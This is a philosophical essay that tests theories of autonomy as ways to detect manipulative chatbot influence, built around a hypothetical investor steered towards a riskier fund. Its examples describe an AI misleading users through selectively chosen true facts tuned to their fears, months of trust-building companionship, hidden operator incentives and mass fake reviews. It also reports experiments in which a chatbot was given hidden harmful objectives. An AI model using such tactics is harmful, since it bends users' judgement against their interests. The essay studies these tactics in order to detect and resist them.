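# Theories of autonomy as tests for manipulative AI influence

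## Autonomy, manipulation and what a workable test must do

Personal autonomy means governing one's own beliefs, choices and life. Manipulation is influence, other than force or rational persuasion, that is wrong because of how it works on a person's judgement. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of both terms. The two disputes are connected, because an account of what makes a belief someone's own is also partly an account of when somebody else has interfered with it. The classic examples are brainwashers, advertisers and false friends, and discussions now include chatbots too. Many people ask chatbots about money, health and relationships, so developers and regulators need a way to tell advice from manipulation. Each main theory of autonomy implies a test that someone could run on a chatbot, but it is far from clear that any of these tests works.

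The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the conditions of self-government into two groups. A person needs certain competences, such as rational thought and self-control, and the desires and values they act on must be authentic, meaning in some sense their own. Autonomy can be local, so a smoker may lack it over cigarettes but have it in the rest of their life. It can also be understood as a minimal status or as an ideal. Most adults have enough autonomy to speak for themselves and be responsible for what they do, but few if any meet the ideal of being wholly free of distorting influences. A test that required the ideal would therefore fail nearly everyone, whether or not they had ever talked to a chatbot.

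Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, drew a similar distinction for AI policy. AI systems can damage authenticity by distorting what people believe or want. They can also damage what Prunkl calls agency by taking away the options or skills people need to act on their beliefs, as when a passenger cannot overrule a driverless car. Manipulation is mainly a problem of authenticity. An example is a campaign that finds and exploits a voter's weak spots.

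Everyone's beliefs are shaped partly by parents, teachers and reading, so authenticity cannot mean freedom from influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), every theory of autonomy has to explain what separates influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction undermine self-government, but disagree about why.

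### Force, deception and persuasion

Suppose Tonya plans to do one thing, Irving wants her to do another, and his reasons have not persuaded her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists what he might try next: making her feel guilty, nagging her, heightening one of her fears, threatening to sulk, or leading her to doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. All of these could reasonably count as manipulation, although none forces her to do anything or requires him to lie.

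Coercion restricts a person's options. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adopts a definition in which a coercer leaves the target only one acceptable choice. A robbery victim who hands over their wallet is still reasoning quite well. Manipulation leaves a person's options unchanged but interferes with their reasoning; in the words of the philosopher Joseph Raz, it "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

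A deceiver intends someone to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, because a manipulator can also use only true statements. For example, someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about recent crashes that really happened, and fact-checking would not detect the manipulation.

Rational persuasion is changing someone's mind by giving reasons and evidence that they can weigh and reject. The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. There is some evidence that patients choose an operation more often when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate, and it is not obvious whether a surgeon who uses this effect is manipulating them. Graphic pictures of what smoking does may give a smoker no new information, yet they do not seem plainly manipulative.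 Where the line falls depends on whether manipulation is defined in terms of trickery, pressure, concealment or disregard for the target's reasons.

The usual explanation of why manipulation violates autonomy is that a choice belongs to a person because it came from their own judgement, so anyone who distorts that judgement takes over part of the choice. Medical ethicists widely hold for this reason that a patient's consent is invalid if a doctor obtained it by manipulation. Sarah Buss has raised two objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation sets out. The first is that manipulators normally rely on their targets to choose, so the targets keep their power of choice. The second is that an autonomous person would not reject all manipulation, since courtship involves a good deal of it. Defenders of the usual explanation can reply that false beliefs and pressure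 make people worse at achieving their own ends, and that the manipulation lovers welcome is not the wrongful kind.

Manipulation may even protect autonomy. Suppose Tonya has decided for herself to leave an abusive partner but wavers, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. *Online manipulation* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) uses cases like this to suggest that manipulation need not involve a loss of autonomy. A loss of autonomy is also not enough to show manipulation, since coercion causes it too. So a test cannot show manipulation just by finding that a person's belief, such as Dana's, is not their own. It must also connect that finding to something the chatbot did.

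### Four theories and one example

The tests come from four families of theory. In reflective endorsement accounts, an attitude is a person's own if they stand behind it on reflection. In historical accounts, it is their own only if it came about in the right way. In relational accounts, autonomy depends on, or partly consists in, a person's relations to others. Reasons-based accounts are about the influence itself, which is manipulative if it does not work through the reasons it gives the person, or if whoever exerts it did not choose it for those reasons.

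An invented case makes the four easier to compare. Dana has £1,000 and asks a chatbot where to put it. The company that runs the chatbot has told it to favour a particular fund, which is riskier than the alternatives. Dana doesn't know about the instruction.

- In version A the chatbot recommends the fund and gives accurate and balanced reasons. It covers the higher expected return, the fees, the chance of a bad year and the safer places where she could put the money.
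- In version B everything the chatbot tells her is again true, but it has selected the facts to fit her worries. Dana has mentioned that she is afraid of never affording a home. She hears that house prices have outrun savings accounts and that the fund's best years beat both, and she does not hear about the year in which it lost a third of its value.
- In version C she gets the same advice as in B, word for word, after months of daily companionship in which she has told the chatbot about her work and her family and come to think of it as a friend.

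Dana buys into the fund in every version, so her behaviour does not show whether the chatbot manipulated her. Checking for false statements would not help either, because no version contains any.

### What changes when the influence comes from an AI system

With a human adviser, one would want to know what the adviser intended. Jongepier and Klenk report that most philosophers have taken manipulation to require intention. They cite Marcia Baron's observation that it sounds odd to apologise for manipulating someone by explaining that one did not mean to. If manipulation does require intention, and chatbots have no intentions, a chatbot can at most be a tool that a person uses to manipulate.

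In Dana's case there is such a person, at the company that wrote the instruction, but often there is none. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, and training that rewards human approval can reward manipulation that wins approval. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulative behaviour could arise in either way without any designer intending it. Simpler software that tries out different screens and notifications, and keeps the ones that raise sales, may also settle on a design that we would call manipulative if a person had picked it.

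Perhaps the intention is the model's own. Carroll and colleagues review several attempts to define intention for machines. Under Henry Ashton's definition, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. To check the last two conditions, an examiner needs the system's model of the world and its measure of success, both of which are hard to extract from a language model. As of 2023, there was no consensus on how to measure intent.

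Philosophers still disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, it is convenient to say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, and we can say so without taking a view on what the program is really like. Carlos Montemayor argues that language models lack communicative intentions because they have no goals or motivations of their own. Attah replies that they may have such intentions in a weak sense, which requires only some freedom within a system of choices. Freire and colleagues find no strong evidence that current systems have the intentionality people ascribe to them.

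Another approach is to look for the intention elsewhere. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists the candidates: the intention of the designer, of the product or service, or of the user, or, in place of intention, the foreseeable effect, as in the law of negligence. In Dana's case the intentions differ. The operator meant to sell a fund, the firm that trained the underlying model may have meant only to build a general assistant, and Dana wanted good advice. One can also define manipulation by a lack of concern for how an influence works, or drop the requirement of intention. Each option has its defenders, and a test that depends on the chatbot's intentions could not be applied until they agreed.

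Scale is a further difficulty. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) puts the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at more than 700 million, and each of them may see a different reply. Advertising law has faced a milder form of this problem. Courts commonly ask how a reasonable person would take an advertisement, and that standard is hard to apply when a company has tailored the message to one person at one moment of the day. Such companies may also produce more versions than they can monitor, or even recover afterwards.

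In one respect, though, a chatbot is easier to examine than a human adviser, whose motives are private. The instruction about Dana's fund is written down, the conversation leaves a transcript, and a developer can keep a record of what it rewarded in training. Researchers can also hold the same kind of conversation without the instruction, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

Shen and colleagues designed an experiment around this possibility. They had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain seek everyday advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and randomly varied whether its prompt contained a hidden incentive, whether that incentive was harmful or benign, and whether the model had a profile of the user. Participants rated their agreement with a relevant statement from 0 to 100 before and after five to ten exchanges. One of the available questions, "Should I start investing?", is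 close to Dana's. For that question, the hidden incentive was commercial, and participants rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The experimenters did not need a theory of machine intention because they had written the incentives themselves.

Such knowledge may also be useful to the person in the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people take advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants also saw the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives on screen during the conversation. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the objective than the other participants' beliefs did.

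Still, records have limits. Smith and colleagues note that a model can pick up a slant in training, in which case there is no instruction to find. The training objective may not reveal the slant either if the model is imitating manipulative text. The records also belong to companies, which have little reason to let outsiders search them for something embarrassing.

### Five requirements for a test

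A theory can be right about autonomy and still not provide a usable test. A workable test must be observable, discriminating, neutral, tamper-resistant and affordable.

A test is observable if an examiner can apply it without guessing about a machine's mind. Anyone with the prompt, the transcript and the fund's record can check whether the operator's instruction favoured one fund and whether the reply left out that fund's losses, but they would have to guess whether the chatbot meant to mislead Dana.

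A discriminating test must flag clear manipulation and pass honest argument. Carroll and colleagues criticise earlier work on recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see online, for equating manipulation with any significant change in a user's preferences. By that standard, version A is as manipulative as version B, and a news service that keeps its readers informed is manipulating them. A simple fact-check is too lenient and passes both B and C.

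A neutral test does not presuppose which belief is right. An examiner who counted Dana as a victim whenever she ended up in the riskier fund would be assuming that the fund is a bad choice, but it isn't for some savers. Such an assumption would be much harder to defend on political questions. Some researchers have tried to avoid it by comparing how users change with how they would have changed without the system. But even without the system, people might have moved to the left or the right, or become more polarised, and somebody still has to decide that this change is the proper benchmark. A neutral test may still check facts on record, such as whether the fund once lost a third of its value.

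A test is tamper-resistant if the influence being tested cannot itself produce a pass. Prunkl argues that observing users' behaviour is not enough and that one must find out whether they endorse their decisions on critical reflection. This is a problem in version C, where Dana may well warmly approve of her purchase but is reflecting on it with a trust that the chatbot spent months building. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on autonomy reports the general worry that manipulation can taint people's reflective judgements as much as the desires they are judging. A questionnaire asking Dana whether the chatbot had manipulated her would have the same weakness. It could also wrongly indicate manipulation, since people asked whether a system has changed them tend to say yes.

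Affordability is the least philosophical of the five requirements, but it rules out a surprising amount. While designing their interface, Smith and colleagues held sessions of about 45 minutes with each of twelve people, in which they went back over the conversation and asked what the person had noticed and why they had replied as they did. Such interviews are a good way to learn what happened to someone, but interviewing one in every ten thousand of ChatGPT's 700 million users each week would take 70,000 sessions and more than 50,000 hours a week. Using software to read transcripts would cost far less, but historical and relational theories depend partly on parts of a person's life that no transcript covers.

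## Reflective endorsement as a test

Reflective endorsement accounts require little knowledge of a person's past. If a belief is Dana's own because she stands behind it on reflection, an examiner can ask her about it without finding out where it came from. Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin gave the view its best-known forms. Christian Tarsney's more recent test for AI-generated text relies instead on what a person would endorse with better information and more time.

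### Frankfurt and Dworkin

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971, reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or lack some desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients, but have no wish to take it. If someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, and he thought having such volitions was essential to being a person. He called a creature without any a wanton. It may be clever at getting what it wants, but it does not care which of its desires moves it to act.

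Frankfurt compared three drug addicts who all give in to the same craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, so in a sense he takes the drug against his own will. The wanton addict has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt held that this addict takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

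The example makes a good case for the view. All three men do the same thing and have the same physical condition, yet the drug-taking seems less the unwilling addict's own than the willing addict's. Frankfurt can explain the difference by their attitudes alone, without deciding whether taking drugs is bad. In his 2004 Stanford lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he described the harmony between a person's higher and lower desires as "purely structural", meaning that it implies nothing about what the person wants. Someone could wholeheartedly want to buy a risky fund, or to give all their money away.

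The lectures also apply the idea to thoughts and feelings. You can have an obsessional thought that the sun is about to explode without really thinking it will. Endorsement doesn't need much deliberation either. According to Frankfurt, people identify by default with most of what they find in their minds, and sometimes only in "weary resignation". So Dana's belief about the fund could be her own even if she had hardly examined it.

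Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, linked autonomy to critical reflection. He held that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in the thesis *Personal Autonomy: Philosophy and Literature*, sets this out as two conditions. Authenticity requires people to identify with their beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. Procedural independence excludes influences that make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual".

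For Dworkin, Dana would have to accept the influence as well as its result. She might be happy to own the fund but unhappy that a company rigged the conversation that led her to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Dworkin for the view that autonomy is a feature of persons, whereas freedom concerns particular acts. On that view, her attitude to one purchase is only a small part of the evidence about her autonomy.

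### Asking Dana

The simplest test is a short interview a few days after the chat. An examiner asks Dana whether she still thinks the fund suits her and whether, on reflection, she is content to think so. Following Dworkin, the examiner also asks whether she is content with how the chatbot brought her to that view. Watson's own essay in the anthology gives a reason for the delay. Some desires affect people's evaluations only while the desires last, and people tend to regret having allowed this once they are calmer. If the chatbot had merely frightened Dana about house prices for an evening, a few days might be enough for her to realise that.

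In version A, where the chatbot gave her balanced reasons, she answers yes to all three questions. The examiner could then tell her about the company's instruction. She might be annoyed, but she already knows the fees, the risks and the alternatives, so she has little reason to change her mind about the fund.

She also answers yes in version B, because she does not know that the fund once lost a third of its value. If the examiner tells her about the loss and asks again, she may well say no. Her answer depends on what the examiner tells her first, and the theory does not specify what that should be.

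In version C, Dana again answers yes, probably more warmly. She might even stand by those answers after learning about the loss, because she trusts the chatbot after months of companionship and assumes it had a good reason for not mentioning the loss.

This interview is easy to conduct and requires no judgment about which investment is best, but it does not distinguish between the three versions. It may also be a poor way to observe endorsement. Wakeman's *Autonomy, second-order states, and critical reflection* cites psychological research indicating that people lack introspective access to their mental processes, which makes their reports weak evidence about their second-order states. Dana can report that she is content with her decision, but she may be wrong about why.

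One could make the interview harder, for example by having Dana reconstruct every influence on her decision and defend it. But *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that undemanding accounts of self-appraisal face fatal counterexamples, while more robust accounts exclude people whom we would ordinarily call autonomous. Many sensible savers could not say why they chose their bank. The paper concludes that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy, which depends instead on whether people's actions flow from their substantive commitments.

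### The regress objection

Suppose Dana says that she stands behind her belief. Her approval is one more attitude, and the examiner can ask whether she stands behind that too, with no obvious place to stop. Watson objected that higher-order desires are simply further desires, with no special authority unless the person identifies with them in turn. But Frankfurt had wanted to use higher-order desires to explain identification.

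Frankfurt had anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that when someone identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves the person no further question to answer. For example, a man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work can properly refuse to discuss whether he wants to want this. Watson thought it arbitrary to end the series by calling a commitment decisive. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, reports that Frankfurt later conceded that his notion of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Peeters thinks Frankfurt's two attempts at an answer end the regress but don't give sufficient grounds for personhood.

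Watson instead distinguished what people value from what they merely desire. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash the racquet into the opponent's face but see nothing good in doing so. An examiner could therefore ask Dana whether the purchase serves anything she thinks worthwhile. She would say it does, because she wants a home, and the chatbot in version B built its case on that wish.

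The interviewer needs a rule for when to stop asking. Stopping once Dana's answers are firm and consistent would end the regress in practice, but a persuasive chatbot can produce such answers, so the most effective influence would be the most likely to pass the test.

### When the endorsement is itself manipulated

Watson asked whether the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that conditions people to enjoy their place in it, might have effective second-order volitions. If they do, they meet Frankfurt's conditions for a free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Compatibilism* describes similar cases, in which manipulation produces someone who meets Frankfurt's conditions but seems neither free nor responsible. Alfred Mele's cases, which belong with the historical accounts, are of this type. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and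 Authenticity*, concluded that appealing to higher-level desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too.

Frankfurt answered that history does not matter. In the 2004 lectures he rejected Aristotle's suggestion that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. He argued that "our current effort to define and to manage ourselves" is what counts, however we came to be in our present situation. In his view, a free will could come from a chain of causes outside our control or from blind chance.

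The causes in those passages operate regardless of what the person wants, whereas a manipulator has a purpose. But in a footnote to the 1971 essay, Frankfurt also considered a manipulator, someone who deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. In his view, both may then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, though neither is solely responsible. He compared them to two people who each flick a different switch for the same light at the same moment.

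This answer has considerable merit. Everyone's attitudes have outside causes, and Frankfurt can still hold the manipulator responsible by saying that in version C the purchase is fully Dana's and the company is fully to blame for it.

The drawback is that an examiner can no longer learn much about the chatbot from Dana's endorsement. If someone can wholeheartedly endorse what a manipulator has instilled in them, a yes in the interview does not rule out manipulation. A no is more informative, since it suggests that something went wrong, but Dana may also say no just because the fund fell last week.

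Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence is meant to exclude endorsement that results from improper influence. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats this as a second kind of response to the regress. Dworkin relies on the procedure that produced a person's attitudes rather than on their structure, as Frankfurt does. To apply Dworkin's condition, an examiner has to know which influences make identification alien. Listing the manipulative ones would be circular, because the test is meant to identify manipulation. Even a good list might be insufficient, since Vice argues that some counterexamples meet both of Dworkin's conditions.

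### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also makes the person's own endorsement the standard, but the endorsement that counts is the one they would give in better circumstances, which he calls semi-ideal. In these circumstances, the person has seen all the available information relevant to the question or choice and has had enough time to deliberate, given its difficulty. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for instance on the public internet.

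These conditions are deliberately modest. The person sees only public information, has limited time, and may reason badly or draw the wrong conclusions. Tarsney wants conditions in which researchers could place real people, at least roughly, and then see what they believe. Philosophers often imagine perfectly informed and rational judges instead, but no one can find out what such a judge would think without making controversial assumptions about rationality.

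He defines deception and manipulation separately and uses "misleading" to cover both. A statement, which can be an output of any length, is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

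"Endorse" here means endorse as appropriate to Dana's actual situation. A fully informed Dana would have no reason to spend another week reading about funds, but she could still advise the actual Dana, who has read nothing, to leave her money where it is for a week and do some reading.

These definitions are unusual in leaving out intention. Tarsney notes that it is hard to attribute intentions to AI systems, but his main reason is that a system that talks people into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Sometimes no human intends to mislead either. A political campaign, for example, may send out thousands of individual messages written by a language model without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading.

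He also drops the requirement of covertness, which Carroll and colleagues had included in their definition. People usually know that an advertisement or a political message is meant to influence them, but it can still manipulate them. He doesn't use truth as the standard either, partly because true statements can mislead by selection, as in Version B, and partly because a truth standard could lead to paternalism. A system that aimed only at justified beliefs might hide evidence about side effects to keep people believing, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe.

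The resulting standard is stricter than the rules we apply to one another. We let a car maker advertise a safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney thinks this is tolerable between humans because we expect it and are roughly equally persuasive. AI systems can do this to millions of people individually, and may become much better at it than we are.

Other definitions of AI deception include more of what he leaves out. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, requires that a system be able to produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, likewise describes systems that induce false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit them. Dana's case fits the survey's description badly, because the company profits from the fund and it is hard to say how the chatbot benefits.

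Berger, in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, criticises Tarsney's definition of deception for considering only behaviour and its effects. Berger argues that the definition therefore fails to capture what people ordinarily mean by strategic deception, includes simple and less dangerous cases, and gives little guidance to researchers who look for deception in a model's internal workings. Berger's alternative uses "g-beliefs" and "g-desires", which are any internal states that guide behaviour in the way beliefs and desires do. Even a thermostat has very limited ones. On this definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to believe a false claim, g-believes that the claim is false, and acts as it does because it g-desires that they believe the claim and g-believes that its behaviour will make them believe it.

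Berger's definition is probably better for finding models that might deceive their developers. But Dana needs protection from misleading advice, even when nobody intended the slant behind it, and Tarsney's definition covers that. Tarsney's definition is also easier to apply from outside, since an examiner with only a transcript and Dana's answers could not establish what the model g-believed. Berger's objection also does not affect Tarsney's definition of manipulation.

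### Applying the test to Dana's belief and her choice

For a question with two possible answers, Tarsney suggests comparing probabilities. Suppose that before the chat Dana thinks the riskier fund is 40% likely to suit her, and that under semi-ideal conditions she would think it 55% likely. The simplest measure of how far off she is at any time is the gap between her estimate at that time and 55%.

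Tarsney also mentions the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If q is her semi-ideal credence and p is the credence being evaluated, the divergence is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). It is zero when the two are equal and grows as p moves away from q.

| | Dana's credence | Gap from 0.55 | Divergence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
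| Before the chat | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.046 | |
| After an overselling chat, as in version B | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.159 | Misleading |
| After a balanced chat, as in version A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 | Passes |

Dana had been too pessimistic about the fund, so the overselling chat moved her in the right direction. It still misled her, because she ended up further from 0.55 than she began. The balanced chat also took her slightly past 0.55, but left her closer to it than before. So the test distinguishes A from B, which the interview could not do, without requiring anyone to decide whether the fund is a good investment.

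The two measures can disagree. A chat that took Dana to 0.695 would reduce the gap to 0.145 and so pass on that measure. But it would raise the divergence from 0.0457 to 0.0463 and so narrowly fail on the other. An examiner would have to choose a measure in advance.

A larger problem is that the verdict depends on where people start. Suppose a neighbour would also settle on 0.55 but starts at 0.10, convinced that all funds are a swindle. If the overselling chat moves the neighbour to 0.80 as well, the gap shrinks from 0.45 to 0.25, so the same words that misled Dana count as an improvement. The two verdicts don't contradict each other, because Tarsney's definition concerns what a statement tends to do to its addressee. But a company whose customers were mostly too pessimistic could oversell to all of them and still get a good average score.

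Choices are harder to place on a scale, so Tarsney only ranks them. The examiner establishes that Dana chose the promoted fund after the chat and what she would have chosen without it, say a savings account. A semi-ideally informed Dana then ranks the options for the actual Dana. If she puts a cheap tracker fund first, the savings account second and the promoted fund third, the chat was manipulative, because it moved the actual Dana from her second-best option to her worst.

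Now suppose she ranks the tracker fund first, the promoted fund second and the savings account third. The test compares her choice with what she would have done unaided, so the chat passes as far as her choice is concerned, even though the chatbot steered her away from the tracker fund. It passes even if it left her far too confident, so a chat can be deceptive about a belief without being manipulative about the choice that follows. A company can also pass by offering something only slightly better than what the customer would have chosen unaided.

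### Measurement and defensive systems

Tarsney proposes three measurements for scoring a whole model. Researchers record people's beliefs or choices at baseline, again after they have seen the model's output, and finally what they endorse under conditions as close to semi-ideal as can be achieved. They repeat this with many people and many questions. If they are concerned about misuse, they can focus on prompts that encourage the model to deceive. Shen and colleagues took the first two measurements in their experiment with GPT-4o, but not the third.

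The order matters because people who go through all three stages reach the last one with the chatbot's arguments still in their heads, so the objection about manipulated endorsement returns. Researchers could avoid this by giving the information to a separate group who never used the chatbot. They would then know what people like Dana endorse on average. But an average can't show what Dana herself would endorse, and endorsement theories are attractive because they focus on the individual's own view.

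Tarsney himself says that measuring models this way is "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He estimates that a single model would take at least thousands of hours of human work. That seems right, since giving 1,000 savers three hours each to read and think about one fund would already take 3,000 hours. Companies can also cheaply retrain a model for a particular marketing or political campaign, and each variant would need its own evaluation.

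So he would rely mostly on what he calls defensive systems, AI systems that detect misleading output from other AI systems and add context to it. In version B, such a system might attach a note that the fund had lost a third of its value in one year. Developers could train it by rewarding notes that move people towards the conclusions other people reached after sustained inquiry. They would still need the expensive measurements, but perhaps only once for each generation of AI systems. A cheaper method is to have evaluators investigate the statements and then score the notes for helpfulness, which is closer to an ordinary user approval rating.

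Defensive systems would work better with what Tarsney calls extreme transparency, where everything an AI system wrote would carry a record of the model that produced it, the prompt, and the full unedited output. In Dana's case, the company's instruction to favour the fund is private, so it is not part of the "available" information, and she would not see it even under semi-ideal conditions. A rule that made prompts public would help to enforce the standard, and would also change it by adding prompts to the information that counts as available.

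Tarsney believes that defensive systems have a natural advantage because it is easier to lead people towards what they would believe on informed reflection than away from it. A truthful system can show them the relevant facts, whereas a misleading one has to keep its story consistent and depends on them not looking elsewhere. As evidence, he notes that most scams fool only a tiny fraction of their targets. He does not claim the advantage is absolute. Scams are weak evidence about a chatbot that has information about Dana's fears.

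The on-screen warnings that Smith and colleagues tested are more relevant evidence, because they sharply reduced the chatbot's influence. But a smaller change in belief is not always better by Tarsney's standard. A warning that stopped Dana at 0.40 in version A would have kept her from moving closer to her semi-ideal belief.

It also matters who controls the defensive system. Tarsney would make such systems compulsory only with very strong assurances of political neutrality, for example if the human feedback came from a random sample of the population. Otherwise he suggests voluntary industry standards or browser plug-ins from non-profit organisations. In a similar dispute, Queloz fears that others could use personal AI advisers to manipulate their users. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that the proposed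 design should rule out interference by third parties if developers follow it. In Dana's case, however, the company that runs the chatbot is itself interfering.

### Who chooses the information

No one can read everything on the public internet that is relevant to where to invest £1,000. Before researchers can create semi-ideal conditions, somebody has to decide what is relevant, shorten it, put it in order and decide how much time is adequate. If an editor included all the information but opened with the fund's best decade and left the bad year until page 40, people might settle on 0.70 rather than 0.55.

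Tarsney avoids judging what it is rational to believe, but he still has to judge which information is relevant. This may be tolerable for an investment, since fees and yearly returns are on record and most people would agree that they matter. The reading list for a question about immigration or abortion would be as controversial as the answer. Researchers could ask both sides to contribute to the list and check each other's material. They could also let participants search for themselves, but then the results would depend partly on how a search engine ranks pages.

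AI-written text threatens the standard more directly. Tarsney warns that AI systems can produce enormous volumes of product reviews, news articles and opinion essays, yet he also uses the public internet as his example of where to find the relevant information. Suppose the company behind Dana's fund publishes a thousand favourable reviews written by a language model, and people who read them along with everything else settle on 0.75 instead of 0.55. The chat that took Dana from 0.40 to 0.80 now passes, even though the chatbot said nothing different, because she started 0.35 away from the new figure and ended 0.05 away.

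One defence is that all the available information should include any public exposure of the fake reviews. Another is to label which texts came from which model, which would let readers discount them. Researchers could also restrict the reading to audited accounts, or to pages published before the campaign began, but each restriction makes them more responsible for deciding which sources people should trust.

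Version C remains difficult even with a perfect reading list. The two clauses concern information and time, and Dana could have plenty of both and still interpret everything she read based on what her friend the chatbot had told her. A separate group of readers would not share her attachment, but a baseline taken on the morning of the purchase would already reflect it. By then the chatbot might have raised her credence from 0.40 to 0.70 through months of casual remarks, and the final conversation would raise it only to 0.80. To measure the whole effect, an examiner would need to know what she thought before the friendship began.

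## Historical accounts as tests

To judge version C, an examiner needs to know what Dana thought before the chatbot became her friend. Such knowledge is essential in historical accounts of autonomy, where two people can endorse the same belief equally firmly, yet differ in whether it is theirs, because they came to it in different ways. In two influential accounts, John Christman asks whether people would reject an attitude if they knew how they came to have it, and Alfred Mele asks whether the process that produced it bypassed their capacities for controlling their own mental life.

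### Christman's conditions

Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), granted that "no person is self-made", so he could not require people to create their values from nothing. He instead proposed three conditions for being autonomous relative to a desire, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993). First, the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended. Second, their lack of resistance must not result from factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, their reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

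Dana did not resist in version B, but she could not see the chatbot choosing facts to fit her fears. Christman's test is whether she would have resisted if she had seen this, and she probably would have.

Two years later, Christman admitted two weaknesses in this model in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), a reply to Mele. Many accidental factors could affect what a person would have done in an imagined situation. People may also judge a trait differently from how they judge the process that produced it. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates their crotchety teacher's methods. As a child, this person might well have resisted the lessons, yet the playing now seems entirely their own.

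In his later versions, Christman therefore applies the test to the trait itself. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he imagines a woman who discovers that she is devoted to revolutionary activities only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would disavow her devotion on learning this, her autonomy is in question. Disliking the origin of her devotion is not enough, because she could still accept the devotion itself, just as people can think their parents were too strict and still accept how they turned out.

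Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, quotes the fullest statement, from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. It concerns some characteristic C, by which Christman means a person's "basic organizing values and commitments". The person is autonomous relative to C if:

1. she has the social, bodily, emotional and mental competence to form effective intentions on the basis of C;
2. she has the general capacity to reflect critically on C and on her other basic motives;
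3. supposing she reflected on C critically and at length, under a variety of conditions and in light of an adequate description of the history behind it,
4. she would not be alienated from C, which would mean both feeling and believing that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life; and
5. no "reflection-distorting factors" would constrain that reflection.

Alienation here is a strong reaction in which people feel constricted by a trait as though by an outside force, and want to reject it and change it as far as they can. Quante objects that this makes the condition too weak, because it excludes only severe inner conflict and does little to settle the many cases between wholehearted endorsement and deep alienation. Dana's case is probably one of these, since she might feel slightly used when she learns about the company's instruction but keep the fund and think no more about it.

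A belief about a fund is also hardly a basic organising value. In 1993 Christman hoped his model would cover "many other cognitive and psychological states", which would include Dana's belief. But she could drop the belief without revising the story of her life, so a test for chatbots has to use a more modest criterion, whether she now rejects it.

### Ann, Beth and bypassing

Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells Mele's case of two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful reflection. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. He also hires brainwashers, who instil Ann's hierarchy of values in Beth and remove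 all competing values. Beth then stays late at the office to review a journal manuscript, which she would not otherwise have done.

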